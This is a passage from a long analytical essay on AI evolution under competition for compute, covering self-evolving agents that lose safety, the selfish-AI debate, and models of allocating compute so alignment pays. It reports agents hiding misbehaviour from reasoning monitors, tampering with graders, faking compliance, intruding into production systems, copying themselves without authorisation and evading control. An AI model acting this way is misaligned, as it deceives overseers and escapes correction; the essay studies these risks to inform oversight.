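Shao and colleagues found a much larger decline in refusals by a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, one of the largest open-weight coding models of its time. The agent spent three rounds summarising lessons from ordinary software problems. With those lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. This suggests that the problem is not limited to small models.

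In another of their tests, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then changed abruptly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test followed one agent and used only ten queries at each check. Still, it suggests that a laboratory can't audit a lineage once and assume the result will last.

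Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, object that Shao and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons don't show that self-evolution caused the failures, because agents' behavior also varies by chance. They paired each evolving personal assistant, which could revise its standing instructions, memory or tools, with an otherwise identical one that couldn't. The assistants used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

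In the final 720 tests, the evolving assistants completed 47.2% of tasks and their partners completed 35.7%. The evolving assistants behaved unsafely in 43.9% of tests, while their partners never did. The tasks came from an automated search for ones on which only the evolving assistant would behave unsafely, so these rates aren't typical. Across all the candidate tasks in the search, the evolving assistants behaved unsafely in 32% of attempts and their partners in 24%. Those figures are a better guide to the size of the gap, though they also come from a search for tasks that would produce one.

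None of these memory experiments includes selection between agents. But if the assistants had been competing for compute, the memories that made them less safe would often have increased their share, because those memories also helped them complete more tasks.

### Forgetting during self-training

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had changed their own weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Qwen2.5 models became less safe after this training, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over a run of 200 training steps. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent's rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5%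 to 55.3%.

This is learning within one model. Shao and colleagues describe SEAgent's change as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites what a model learned earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect, so letting the models choose their own tasks may make little difference. Training a copy for just as long on tasks chosen by people would be a useful control. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started without the training that teaches a model to refuse, so they had less alignment to lose.

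Forgetting counts as redesign in Price's equation, and it could affect every lineage that trains its successors further, however compute is allocated. When the team later gave one Absolute-Zero model brief safety training, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. This training used extra compute, so a lineage that skipped it would have had more left for research.

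The team's results on tools are weaker evidence of decline. Agents built on eight leading models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the experiment didn't compare them with the same agents before they evolved. The results show that the models often wrote insecure code, but not whether evolution made them do so more often.

### Which safeguards helped

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a self-improving system can stay safe without human input. The safeguards researchers have tried so far recover only part of the loss, and most need people to design them.

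Simple instructions helped to varying degrees. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4%. A similar instruction in the winning AFlow workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to only 13.1%. Asking agents to check software from the internet before turning it into a tool produced the largest gain. Qwen3-235B then rejected 69.0% of the malicious projects, up from 7.3%.

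Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful requests, which largely prevented the decline in safety. But the agents also refused harmless tasks more often and completed fewer of them. A laboratory that scored agents only on harmless tasks would give these safer agents less compute.

Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. On traces from Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from revised instructions or memories, but only 55% of those from tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code. If a laboratory dropped every agent that the monitor flagged, it would remove faulty memories much faster than faulty tools. After several rounds, most of the remaining faults could be in the tools.

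## If people hand out the compute, do they control what evolves?

In most of the experiments with AI agents, people chose the tests and could stop any agent, yet some agents cheated and others stopped refusing harmful requests. Participants in a dispute that began in 2023 agree that AI systems can evolve and that evolution outside human control would be dangerous. They disagree about whether people still decide the direction of evolution when companies compete and the systems under selection become more intelligent.

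### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, he concludes, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Here, "selfish" describes any system that spreads its own information, such as its weights or design, often at the expense of others. The system doesn't need selfish intent. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more offspring than lions that spare them, so the behaviour spreads whatever the lions intend.

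The case for the first premise begins with competition, which pushes companies and armed forces to give work to AI agents because agents are cheaper and faster than people. At first, staff check the results carefully. After months without a correction, the checks look like a needless expense, and a company that drops them gains on its rivals. Agents then receive vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and authority over other agents. Eventually AI systems develop the next generation of AI systems, and people have less influence over what that generation is like.

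Companies give their agents different rules. One might forbid its agents to break the law, while another tells them only not to get caught. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can also break the law when they expect to get away with it. Suppose breaking a law earns an agent 10 units and carries a 10% chance of a 50-unit fine. The expected profit is 5 units, so selection favours agents that break the law. At a 30% chance of the same fine, they would lose 5 units on average, and selection would favour law-abiding agents. Which agents win therefore depends on enforcement as well as competition.

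Hendrycks also expects agents to persist if they are hard to switch off. A business is more likely to drop an agent it can easily do without than one that runs its daily operations.

He compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, became far stronger and could learn other games, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Developers moved to AlphaZero's approach because it worked better. That shift made programs less transparent, but it doesn't show that selfish traits have become more common.

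Hendrycks argues that breeding AI systems for good behaviour may not work. An agent that recognises when people are checking can behave well only during checks. A developer that breeds unselfish agents may lose to one that doesn't, and by the time a fault appears, people may depend on the agent too heavily to remove it. He accepts that worldwide coordination could stop the process by ending the competition that drives it.

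### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum post about their argument, also accepts that the market constantly weeds out unsuccessful AI systems. Boudry and Friederich object that we can infer very little from these conditions about which traits will spread, since wolves and lapdogs both meet them. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only when selection is blind.

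To make the difference precise, they use a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. His "Darwinian spaces" place evolving populations along several scales, from textbook cases of natural selection to marginal ones. AI development differs from the textbook case in at least four ways:

| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate design |
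| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals and much older systems |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating in the wild | Choices by people with some foresight |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, which made many dogs meek. Other breeders produced dogs for fighting. Domestication therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and an army could breed very dangerous AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

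The two philosophers regard current AI as domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild. AI does more of the development work now than when they wrote, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But writing a successor's code is different from deciding whether the company will train and sell it.

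They then use the history of aviation to address whether market competition could defeat the breeders' intentions. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators enforce standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Regulation and lawsuits had the same effect as raising the expected fine for the rule-breaking agents above.

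Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings far less well. But they argue that many uses will bring many kinds of testing, and that farmers bred plants and animals for millennia without understanding genetics, although some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

The aviation analogy works best for problems that customers can see and trace to a company, such as a plane crash or an agent that ignores its instructions. Customers can't punish a problem they never notice, like an agent that behaves well only during checks. The market could therefore make AI systems safer in visible ways without fixing hidden problems.

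Boudry and Friederich also consider hidden faults. They argue that an AI system that pretends to be docile must already have selfish motives, so the pretence can't explain where selfishness comes from. They also argue that, for selection to be the cause, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's experiment with Avida is a counterexample to the first point, because his programs had no motives. He tested them and deleted the fast copiers, which bred programs that copied slowly only during the test. The experiment partly supports the second point, because Ofria noticed the rising speeds and changed his method. However, he could measure copying speed directly in the main environment, and AI laboratories have no equally direct measure of alignment.

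### What if AI "goes feral"?

An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and regains control of its own reproduction. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems could do the same. They would, like Hendrycks, expect these systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations.

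The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines an army that wants the perfect soldier. It builds a robot factory in a walled jungle, and millions of robots fight for control of it. The winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. People own the land, the wall and the factory, but they don't choose which robots reproduce. A laboratory could be in the same position if it owned its chips but let its models determine which of them used the chips.

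Boudry and Friederich think that very intelligent AI systems that escaped human control would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind evolution. This would make them less likely to develop the animal-like drives that blind evolution can produce, but people still wouldn't be in control, because the AI systems would choose the selection criteria.

### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues challenge the comparison with farm animals in an April 2026 paper. People bred animals and crops for traits such as coat colour or the size of a maize plant, which didn't affect people's control over reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and people control other species because their own cognitive capacity is superior. Müller and colleagues warn that this selection means "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying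 Yet?*, 2026).

Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which engineers have improved for decades. They now play far better than any person, yet they are as easy to control as ever. This shows that capability can grow without any drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about the ability to escape, because chess skill doesn't help a system get around security. Programming skill does help, and it is one of the main abilities developers select for in AI.

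How selection for capability affects controllability depends largely on the correlation between the two. Suppose selection raises average capability by one standard deviation per generation, and successors resemble their parents exactly. If the correlation is −0.3, average controllability falls by 0.3 standard deviations per generation. If it is +0.3, average controllability rises by the same amount. The correlation was probably close to zero or positive in dogs and cattle, but nobody has measured it for AI. *SpecBench* and *DecepEval* gave mixed results on whether more capable models cheat or mislead less, and neither measured how hard a model would be to stop.

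According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a summary from the institute where Szathmáry works, any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade it. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Suppose a control measure removes 99% of ordinary copies in each round but only 50% of a rare variant, and the survivors then copy themselves until the population returns to its original size. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies rises 50-fold each round. If the variant starts as one copy in a million, it makes up 11% of the population after three rounds and 86% after four.

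The process needs a large population with a variant that can partly evade control. Five lineages in a data centre probably wouldn't contain one at the start, but millions of agents with slightly different prompts might. The variant wouldn't have to be clever. The institute's summary gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals' behaviour without any intelligence.

Boudry accepts that attempts to eradicate feral AI would breed hardier strains. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He mentions an exception, the large animals that prehistoric people hunted to extinction, but argues that feral AI would differ because it would face loyal AI systems as well as people. That defence works only if the loyal systems are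 about as capable as the feral ones and have enough compute, so it depends on who has been winning the competition for chips.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that AI has a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, so users, hobbyists and rival companies influence which versions spread. Even if a developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many separate breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and dog breeders with different aims produced very different dogs. Many selectors with different tastes should make it less likely that all AI evolves towards the same selfish type.

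This is a good argument as long as the selectors want different things. But breeders of sheepdogs and lapdogs didn't have to outbid each other for a limited supply of food. AI lineages with different purposes all need chips, so any trait that helps a lineage get more of them gives it an advantage, whatever its users want it for. Competition for compute could favor the same traits in otherwise different lineages.

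### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticism into a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even a breeder with full control can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

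Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one task out of 10,000. A laboratory that runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and it would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In a million tasks after release, the model would fail about 100 times on average. In a competition for compute, a lineage with this fault would usually score the same as one without it, so selection wouldn't remove the fault.

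Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), responds that breeders have always judged by outward traits and knew nothing of genes until recently. This is true, but a rare fault matters more in AI, because a vicious dog endangers the people near it, while copies of one model can run in thousands of companies at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents built on the same few models will share weaknesses and may fail together. AI developers do have an advantage over medieval breeders, because they can examine a model's weights and have begun to work out what some of them do.

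The reply adds that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse. An agent that works alone for two days gets more done than one that asks permission before every step, but it is harder to supervise because people see less of what it does. If compute goes to the more productive agent, selection favors agents that are harder to supervise, even if nobody opposes supervision.

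The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle. They want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think that AI could cause the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear energy for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, because people burned fossil fuels instead. But he allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

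Boudry's most important reply concerns deception. A moth with deceptive markings leaves more offspring if the deception works. But once a language model is in use, Boudry argues, its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He therefore thinks current models only appear deceptive, because they have learned to imitate deceptive people.

Even if this reply holds for current models, it would not hold in a competition for compute. The allocation rule would give more compute to lineages with better test results, so models that successfully deceived their testers would leave more descendants. The competition the reader proposed would therefore add the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing.

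### Does selection act on whole AI systems?

Boudry found support in an essay by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) argues that people wrongly picture AI as a kind of creature. Evolution selected whole organisms, which had to survive in order to reproduce, so self-preservation became the basis of everything else. AI development selects parameters, model designs and training procedures for how well they perform tasks. The survival of any particular system isn't part of the objective. Developers can shut a model down and reuse the training procedure that produced it.

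Many AI products are also temporary combinations of several models, with no lasting individual that could compete. Drexler similarly describes automated AI research as a faster development process in which many tools build and replace one another. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals or imitate the human desire to survive, but argues that such drives don't arise by default and that developers can build very capable systems without them.

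Competition for compute would change some of this. If a rule gives chips to lineages, selection partly rewards lineages for persisting, even if each model in them runs for only a week. The strength of this effect would depend on how freely improvements spread. If every useful training method could spread to every lineage, methods would compete more than lineages would, and the result would look more like Drexler's pool of resources. Lineages would be more like organisms if improvements stayed within the lineage that found them.

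Drexler worries that selection will produce AI that is too good at pleasing people. Companies selected social media algorithms for engagement, and the algorithms contributed to addiction and polarisation even though they had no desire to survive. Like Boudry, Drexler compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but he still sees a serious danger in it, because breeders can get exactly what they select for and regret it.

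*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a less reassuring comparison. It likens people who train AI to natural selection, because they reward the behaviour they want without knowing which internal structures produce it. The same is true of dog breeders, so people can choose every selection criterion without knowing what they have bred.

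### Who chooses when companies compete?

Compute allocation inside a company is close to a breeder scenario. Managers divide the compute between research, customers and the training of the next model. They may choose badly or rely on misleading scores, but they can explain their criteria and change them.

How much compute each company gets depends mostly on how much money it has. Customers pay for the models they prefer, investors back the companies they expect to succeed, and the companies spend much of the money on chips. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue and spend the same fraction of it on compute. If one doubles its revenue every year and the other grows by 50%, the first will be buying 81% of their combined compute after five years. This is the proportional rule from the earlier example, with revenue as the score.

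Anthropic's deal to rent xAI's data centres shows how quickly this can work. Anthropic made the deal soon after its revenue more than tripled in one quarter, and the rent alone could take half of that revenue. Epoch AI's growth estimates also imply that OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute rises by about a third each year.

A company can buy chips with investors' money years before its models earn enough to pay for them, so a lineage of models may gain compute because investors expect it to succeed. This selection rewards real promise, but it also rewards companies that exaggerate.

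As AI uses more of the world's chips, everyone else who needs them has to compete for them too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that compute could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years, until robots expand the supply of chips, according to a summary in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Compute would then go to whoever could pay the most, and less valuable uses, such as making short entertainment videos, would become too expensive.

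Nobody chooses this criterion for the market as a whole. A programmer picks the model that writes the best code, an investor looks for a profit, and xAI rents out a data centre. Each decision is deliberate, but no one decided that models that are good at programming should get more of the world's compute than other models. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when people changed a breed by favouring certain animals without planning to change it. Boudry and Friederich mention it as a stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection, and it describes competition between AI companies better than either extreme does.

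*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that determine which organisms survive. Of these groups, regulators come closest to setting the selection criteria for the whole market, since a law can change the costs of unsafe behaviour for every company at once.

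The same report distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure, which weakens part of Hendrycks's case. A company that cuts its safety checks to save money is responding to competitive pressure, and its models may be the same as before. Selection occurs only if some heritable trait of the models affects which of them spread. Cutting checks makes it easier for harmful traits to spread, but it doesn't ensure that such traits exist or that they bring in revenue.

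The report highlights the risk that selection could favour aggression or dishonesty if people judge AI systems by their performance relative to others, or if the systems have to gain control of a limited resource. A competition for shares of compute meets both conditions. But the report leaves open whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

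A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described in the report, suggests that the outcome of selection also depends on which model it starts with. Populations of agents played a game in which cooperation benefits the group but costs the individual, and each generation could inherit successful strategies from the last. Agents built on Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. Those built on GPT-4 began at around 70% and declined, while those built on Gemini were often below 60%. The experiment used old models and a single game, but it gives some support to Boudry's view that a history of selection for docility could still have an effect under competition.

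Commercial selection probably favours some kinds of alignment, because customers don't want agents that delete their files. It can also favour persuasion over accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, training models on the messages that won over an audience usually made misleading messages more common. Customers and investors select for the qualities they can see, and competition between companies has no manager who could decide to look for the others.

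### From breeder to ecosystem

According to Open Forum, Müller and colleagues recognise that catastrophe is less likely while people keep a breeder's control. The process could still move towards an ecosystem scenario in several ways, some of which would not involve an escape.

People could lose control in one way if managers inside a laboratory come to approve the models' recommendations for dividing the compute without reading them. Hendrycks predicts this gradual loss of oversight.

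People could also lose control of selection through the market. AI agents increasingly hire other AI systems for parts of a task, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that they may prefer fellow AI systems to people because of speed, cost, compatibility or even bias. If agents chose most of the models that other agents used, revenue, and therefore compute, would follow the agents' preferences. People would still own every chip, but they would no longer be the main selectors.

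Agents could also earn money and rent chips for themselves. The six agents in *OpenLife* have earned their first outside income, though people set up that experiment and can end it. An agent that could pay to run itself and modified copies of itself would control its own reproduction, which is how Boudry and Friederich define going feral.

The last route is escape. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or without authorisation. They say this is not yet a result of evolution, but it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. To evolve, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep running for many generations while people tried to shut them down.

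Compute is an obstacle here too, because a frontier model needs expensive chips that their owners have good reason to watch, whereas a computer virus can run on almost any machine. Smaller models need much less compute, so they could spread more easily but would probably be less capable. If compute becomes as expensive as Patel expects, stolen processor time will be harder to hide, and an escaped lineage will do better if it can earn money.

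Most of these changes are gradual, so regulators may not notice when a breeder scenario ends. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system of agents around a model, because a model that can't evolve by itself may be part of a system that can.

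## Could compute be allocated so that alignment pays?

Whoever allocates compute sets the criteria for receiving it, so a laboratory could in principle give more to aligned lineages. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT work out when selection would favour alignment even though it uses up resources. They find that people have to direct their help to aligned systems and be fairly good at recognising them. Prosperity that benefits every lineage equally does not change their shares of compute.

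### Rewarding the right systems

The basic unit of the model is an instance, a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of a reference model. A lineage's size is therefore the compute it holds. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on work for people, while a self-directed instance spends everything on producing more instances. Four quantities determine which type grows faster in a normal generation:

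- m is the yield, the number of new instances that a self-directed instance can pay for.
- c is the cost of alignment, as a share of the yield.
- B is the reward that an instance receives if people decide to help it, also as a share of the yield.
- s is the accuracy of that decision. People help an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

On average, an aligned instance leaves m(1 − c + sB) offspring and a self-directed one leaves m(1 + (1 − s)B). The difference is m(rB − c), where r = 2s − 1. Selection favours full alignment if s is above one half and

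rB ≥ c

The coefficient r is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. Lo and Zhao compare the condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, with accuracy in place of relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, behavior that helps a relative but harms the helper can spread if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the harm.

The table shows the effect of accuracy when the reward is 0.5, the cost is 0.2 and m is 1. In the last column, the two types start with equal shares.

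| Accuracy (s) | rB | Aligned offspring | Self-directed offspring | Aligned share after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 15% |

At a test accuracy of 0.6, people still help aligned instances more often than self-directed ones, but the extra help doesn't make up for the disadvantage of being aligned. A laboratory with tests this inaccurate would have to double the reward to offset that disadvantage.

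Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that something like this reward already exists between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. The benefit goes to the company that bore the burden of the practice, as the model requires. But recruits judge companies rather than models, and only on the practices they hear about.

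### Alignment as insurance

Alignment can also survive when the rewards for it don't make up for the growth lost to it. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power failure can stop all of them at once. If people then restart the aligned copies first, an aligned lineage loses less in a shared failure, though it grows more slowly in normal times.

Suppose people give no rewards in normal times and only restart instances after failures. The share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest in the long run is then

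f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, h_H is people's capacity to restore an instance, and h_A is the AI's capacity to restore itself. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The other two terms reduce it, because people restore some self-directed instances by mistake and because an AI that can restart itself needs less insurance.

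For example, if the chance of failure is 5% per generation, alignment reduces the growth factor by 10%, accuracy is perfect and the AI can't restore itself, the formula gives an aligned share of one half. If m is 2, a fully self-directed lineage doubles every normal generation but dies out at the first failure. A fully aligned lineage grows 1.8-fold in normal generations and, if h_H is 1, stays the same size in a failure. A half-aligned lineage grows 1.9-fold in normal generations and loses half its instances in a failure. Over 100 generations with five failures, the half-aligned lineage ends up about 5.3 times as large as the fully aligned one.

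If a faulty shared tool corrupted many lineages, for example, a laboratory could use this effect by restarting only those with good audit records. But the effect is fragile. With failures in 2% of generations and a 10% penalty for alignment, selection favours no alignment at all once the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20% of people's capacity to restore it, even if people judge perfectly.

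The insurance also works best if copies in the same lineage behave independently, so that some are aligned when a failure occurs. If they all behave the same way in any one generation, the 20% limit falls to about 0.6%. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, which makes direct rewards the safer choice.

Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters and checked how often selection favoured enough alignment to sustain the human population. It did in 2.4% of the combinations with no direct reward and in 36.4% with a reward of 0.2. The parameter ranges are guesses, so these percentages aren't probabilities, but they show how much more a direct reward can achieve than help after failures.

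### How the advantage disappears

AI that needs less human help has less to gain from alignment. In the model, a lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of work for people, and selection favours whichever gives more protection per unit of resources. With an accuracy of 0.95, a 10% cost and h_H set to 1, a unit of resources spent on alignment brings nine units of restoration. Alignment survives if a unit spent on backups brings eight, but the favoured share of alignment drops straight to zero if it brings ten.

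Help can also be spread too thinly as the AI population grows. If the AI's own capacity in the insurance example is instead 10% of people's, selection favours an aligned share of about 40%. If the AI population then doubles while people's total capacity stays the same, each instance gets half as much help and the share falls to 31%. It reaches zero by the time the population is six times its original size. Auditing would face the same problem if the number of models grew faster than the number of auditors.

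Evaluation takes effort, and people who leave it to others may get the same benefits. Suppose evaluators have an accuracy of 0.8 and everyone else helps at random. With a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.2, average accuracy must be at least 0.7, so evaluators must make at least two thirds of the decisions about whom to help. If aligned AI benefits everyone equally, evaluators put in extra effort for no extra benefit. Lo and Zhao show that selection among people then eliminates the evaluators. In their model this happens over human generations, but a company that pays for audits that its rivals rely on has the same reason to stop.

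Punishing bad behaviour has a different problem. In another version of the model, people cut the compute of any instance they judge to be self-directed, and they judge wrongly 10% of the time. Genuine compliance reduces an instance's growth by 10%. An instance can instead fake compliance, which reduces growth by 15%, or reproduce outside human control, which reduces it by 20%. Both methods always avoid the penalty. The table gives growth relative to an unpenalised, self-directed instance.

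| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Only appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Genuine compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't make up for what instances lose by complying, and a stronger one does too much harm to compliant instances that people punish by mistake. The range widens if people make fewer mistakes, and at an error rate of 5%, no penalty is too strong. But if instances lose less by appearing compliant than by complying, genuine compliance can't win at any penalty.

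Models already show both kinds of evasion. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models that were strongly penalised for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning hid the misbehaviour and continued it. They also cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case involved lineages competing for compute, so the cases show behaviour that selection could act on but don't show that selection caused it.

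Finally, alignment that depends on restrictions can fade when the restrictions end. Suppose alignment puts instances at a 5% disadvantage in each generation and people no longer favour aligned systems. After 50 generations without a shared failure, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its starting value. The decline may be hard to notice at first. In simulations where people still preferentially restored aligned instances, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, even though selection was slowly moving the populations towards aligned shares of 20% to 48%.

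### Putting safety in the score

The most direct way to build such a reward into an allocation rule is to add a safety score to each lineage's growth factor:

growth factor = capability + w × safety

Suppose one lineage has a capability of 1.2 and a safety score of 0.5, and another has 1.1 and 0.9. With a weight w of 0.2, their growth factors are 1.30 and 1.28, so the less safe lineage grows faster. Raising w to 0.3 changes the factors to 1.35 and 1.37, so the safer lineage grows faster.

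The weight determines how much extra capability a lineage needs to make up for poor safety. If the less safe lineage raised its capability by another 0.1, the weight would have to be above 0.5 for the safer one to win. Safety scores usually have a maximum, such as refusing 100% of harmful requests, while capability can keep growing. A fixed weight would therefore matter less and less unless the laboratory also limited how much a lineage could grow by being more capable.

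The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. The AFlow search gave safety no weight, and refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. Memories of refusals limited a similar decline in other agents but made them complete fewer harmless tasks, and a safety bonus would have to offset that loss. The bonus would also reward whatever the safety test measured, so if the test counted only refusals, a lineage could gain compute by refusing reasonable requests.

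### A minimum standard for any compute

A laboratory could instead set a minimum score on a safety test. Lineages that scored below it would get no compute, however capable they were, and the rest would compete on capability alone.

In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is a penalty of 100%. With the costs in the table above and a 10% error rate, compliant instances grow by 0.81 and those that only appear compliant grow by 0.85. Genuinely compliant instances would grow faster only if the error rate were below about 5.6%.

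Errors matter even more if one failed test removes a whole lineage. A safe lineage with a 10% chance of failing each round has only a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. If the laboratory removes a lineage only after it fails two independent tests in the same round, the safe lineage's chance of surviving ten rounds rises to 90%. An unsafe lineage that each test catches 90% of the time would then have a 19% chance of surviving each round, up from 10%, so it still wouldn't last long. Retesting doesn't help catch a lineage that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it would pass the second test for the same reason it passed the first.

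A threshold also gives no reward for exceeding it. If further safety work slows growth, a lineage that scores 91 on a test with a pass mark of 90 will outgrow one that scores 99. The laboratory could raise the pass mark over time, though it would need tests good enough to tell the two lineages apart.

Thresholds are most useful for things software can check reliably, such as whether a lineage stayed within its compute budget or tried to reach a forbidden network. They are much riskier for a vague quality like honesty, because tests for it are wrong more often and it may be easy to imitate convincingly.

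### Fresh tests and old copies

New tests each round stop lineages from succeeding by memorising old questions or evolving to fit them. Changing the opponents worked in Core War, but changing the questions didn't help on its own in Eicher's simulation.

New questions can reveal faults the old ones missed only if they cover what the old ones left out. Suppose a model leaks private data only when it uses a certain email tool. A thousand new questions that never involve the tool won't reveal the fault either. To find it, the laboratory has to test different kinds of situations or look at what models do in ordinary work. It also has to give every lineage the same new test, or one may gain compute because its questions were easier.

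Keeping earlier copies lets a laboratory undo a bad redesign. If it finds a fault in generation 12 that a stored copy of generation 6 doesn't have, it can restart the lineage from generation 6. Testing the stored generations one by one to find where the fault began could be slow. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the laboratory could start in the middle and halve the range each time, which would locate the change in about four tests.

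When much of an agent's behaviour comes from the software around its weights, storing the weights isn't enough. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tool libraries, model merges, the reward models used in training, and deployment settings. These records could show which change introduced a fault, provided the agents can't edit them.

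Keeping locked copies in the competition, as in Harris's theorem, protects fitness but not alignment. A locked copy of a deceptive model stays deceptive, and if deception helps a model win compute, locking helps preserve it. A laboratory would do better to keep the copies that passed the most thorough audits, even if others had higher scores. An old copy can still have a fault that no audit has found.

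### Limits on share and speed

A cap on each lineage's share keeps alternatives running. In the earlier example, lineages A, B and C had about 85%, 14% and 1.5% of the chips after ten rounds. If no lineage may use more than 50%, and the rest goes to the others in proportion to their claims, the shares become 50%, 45% and 5%. C then has about three times as many chips, which it could use for an experiment that might let it recover.

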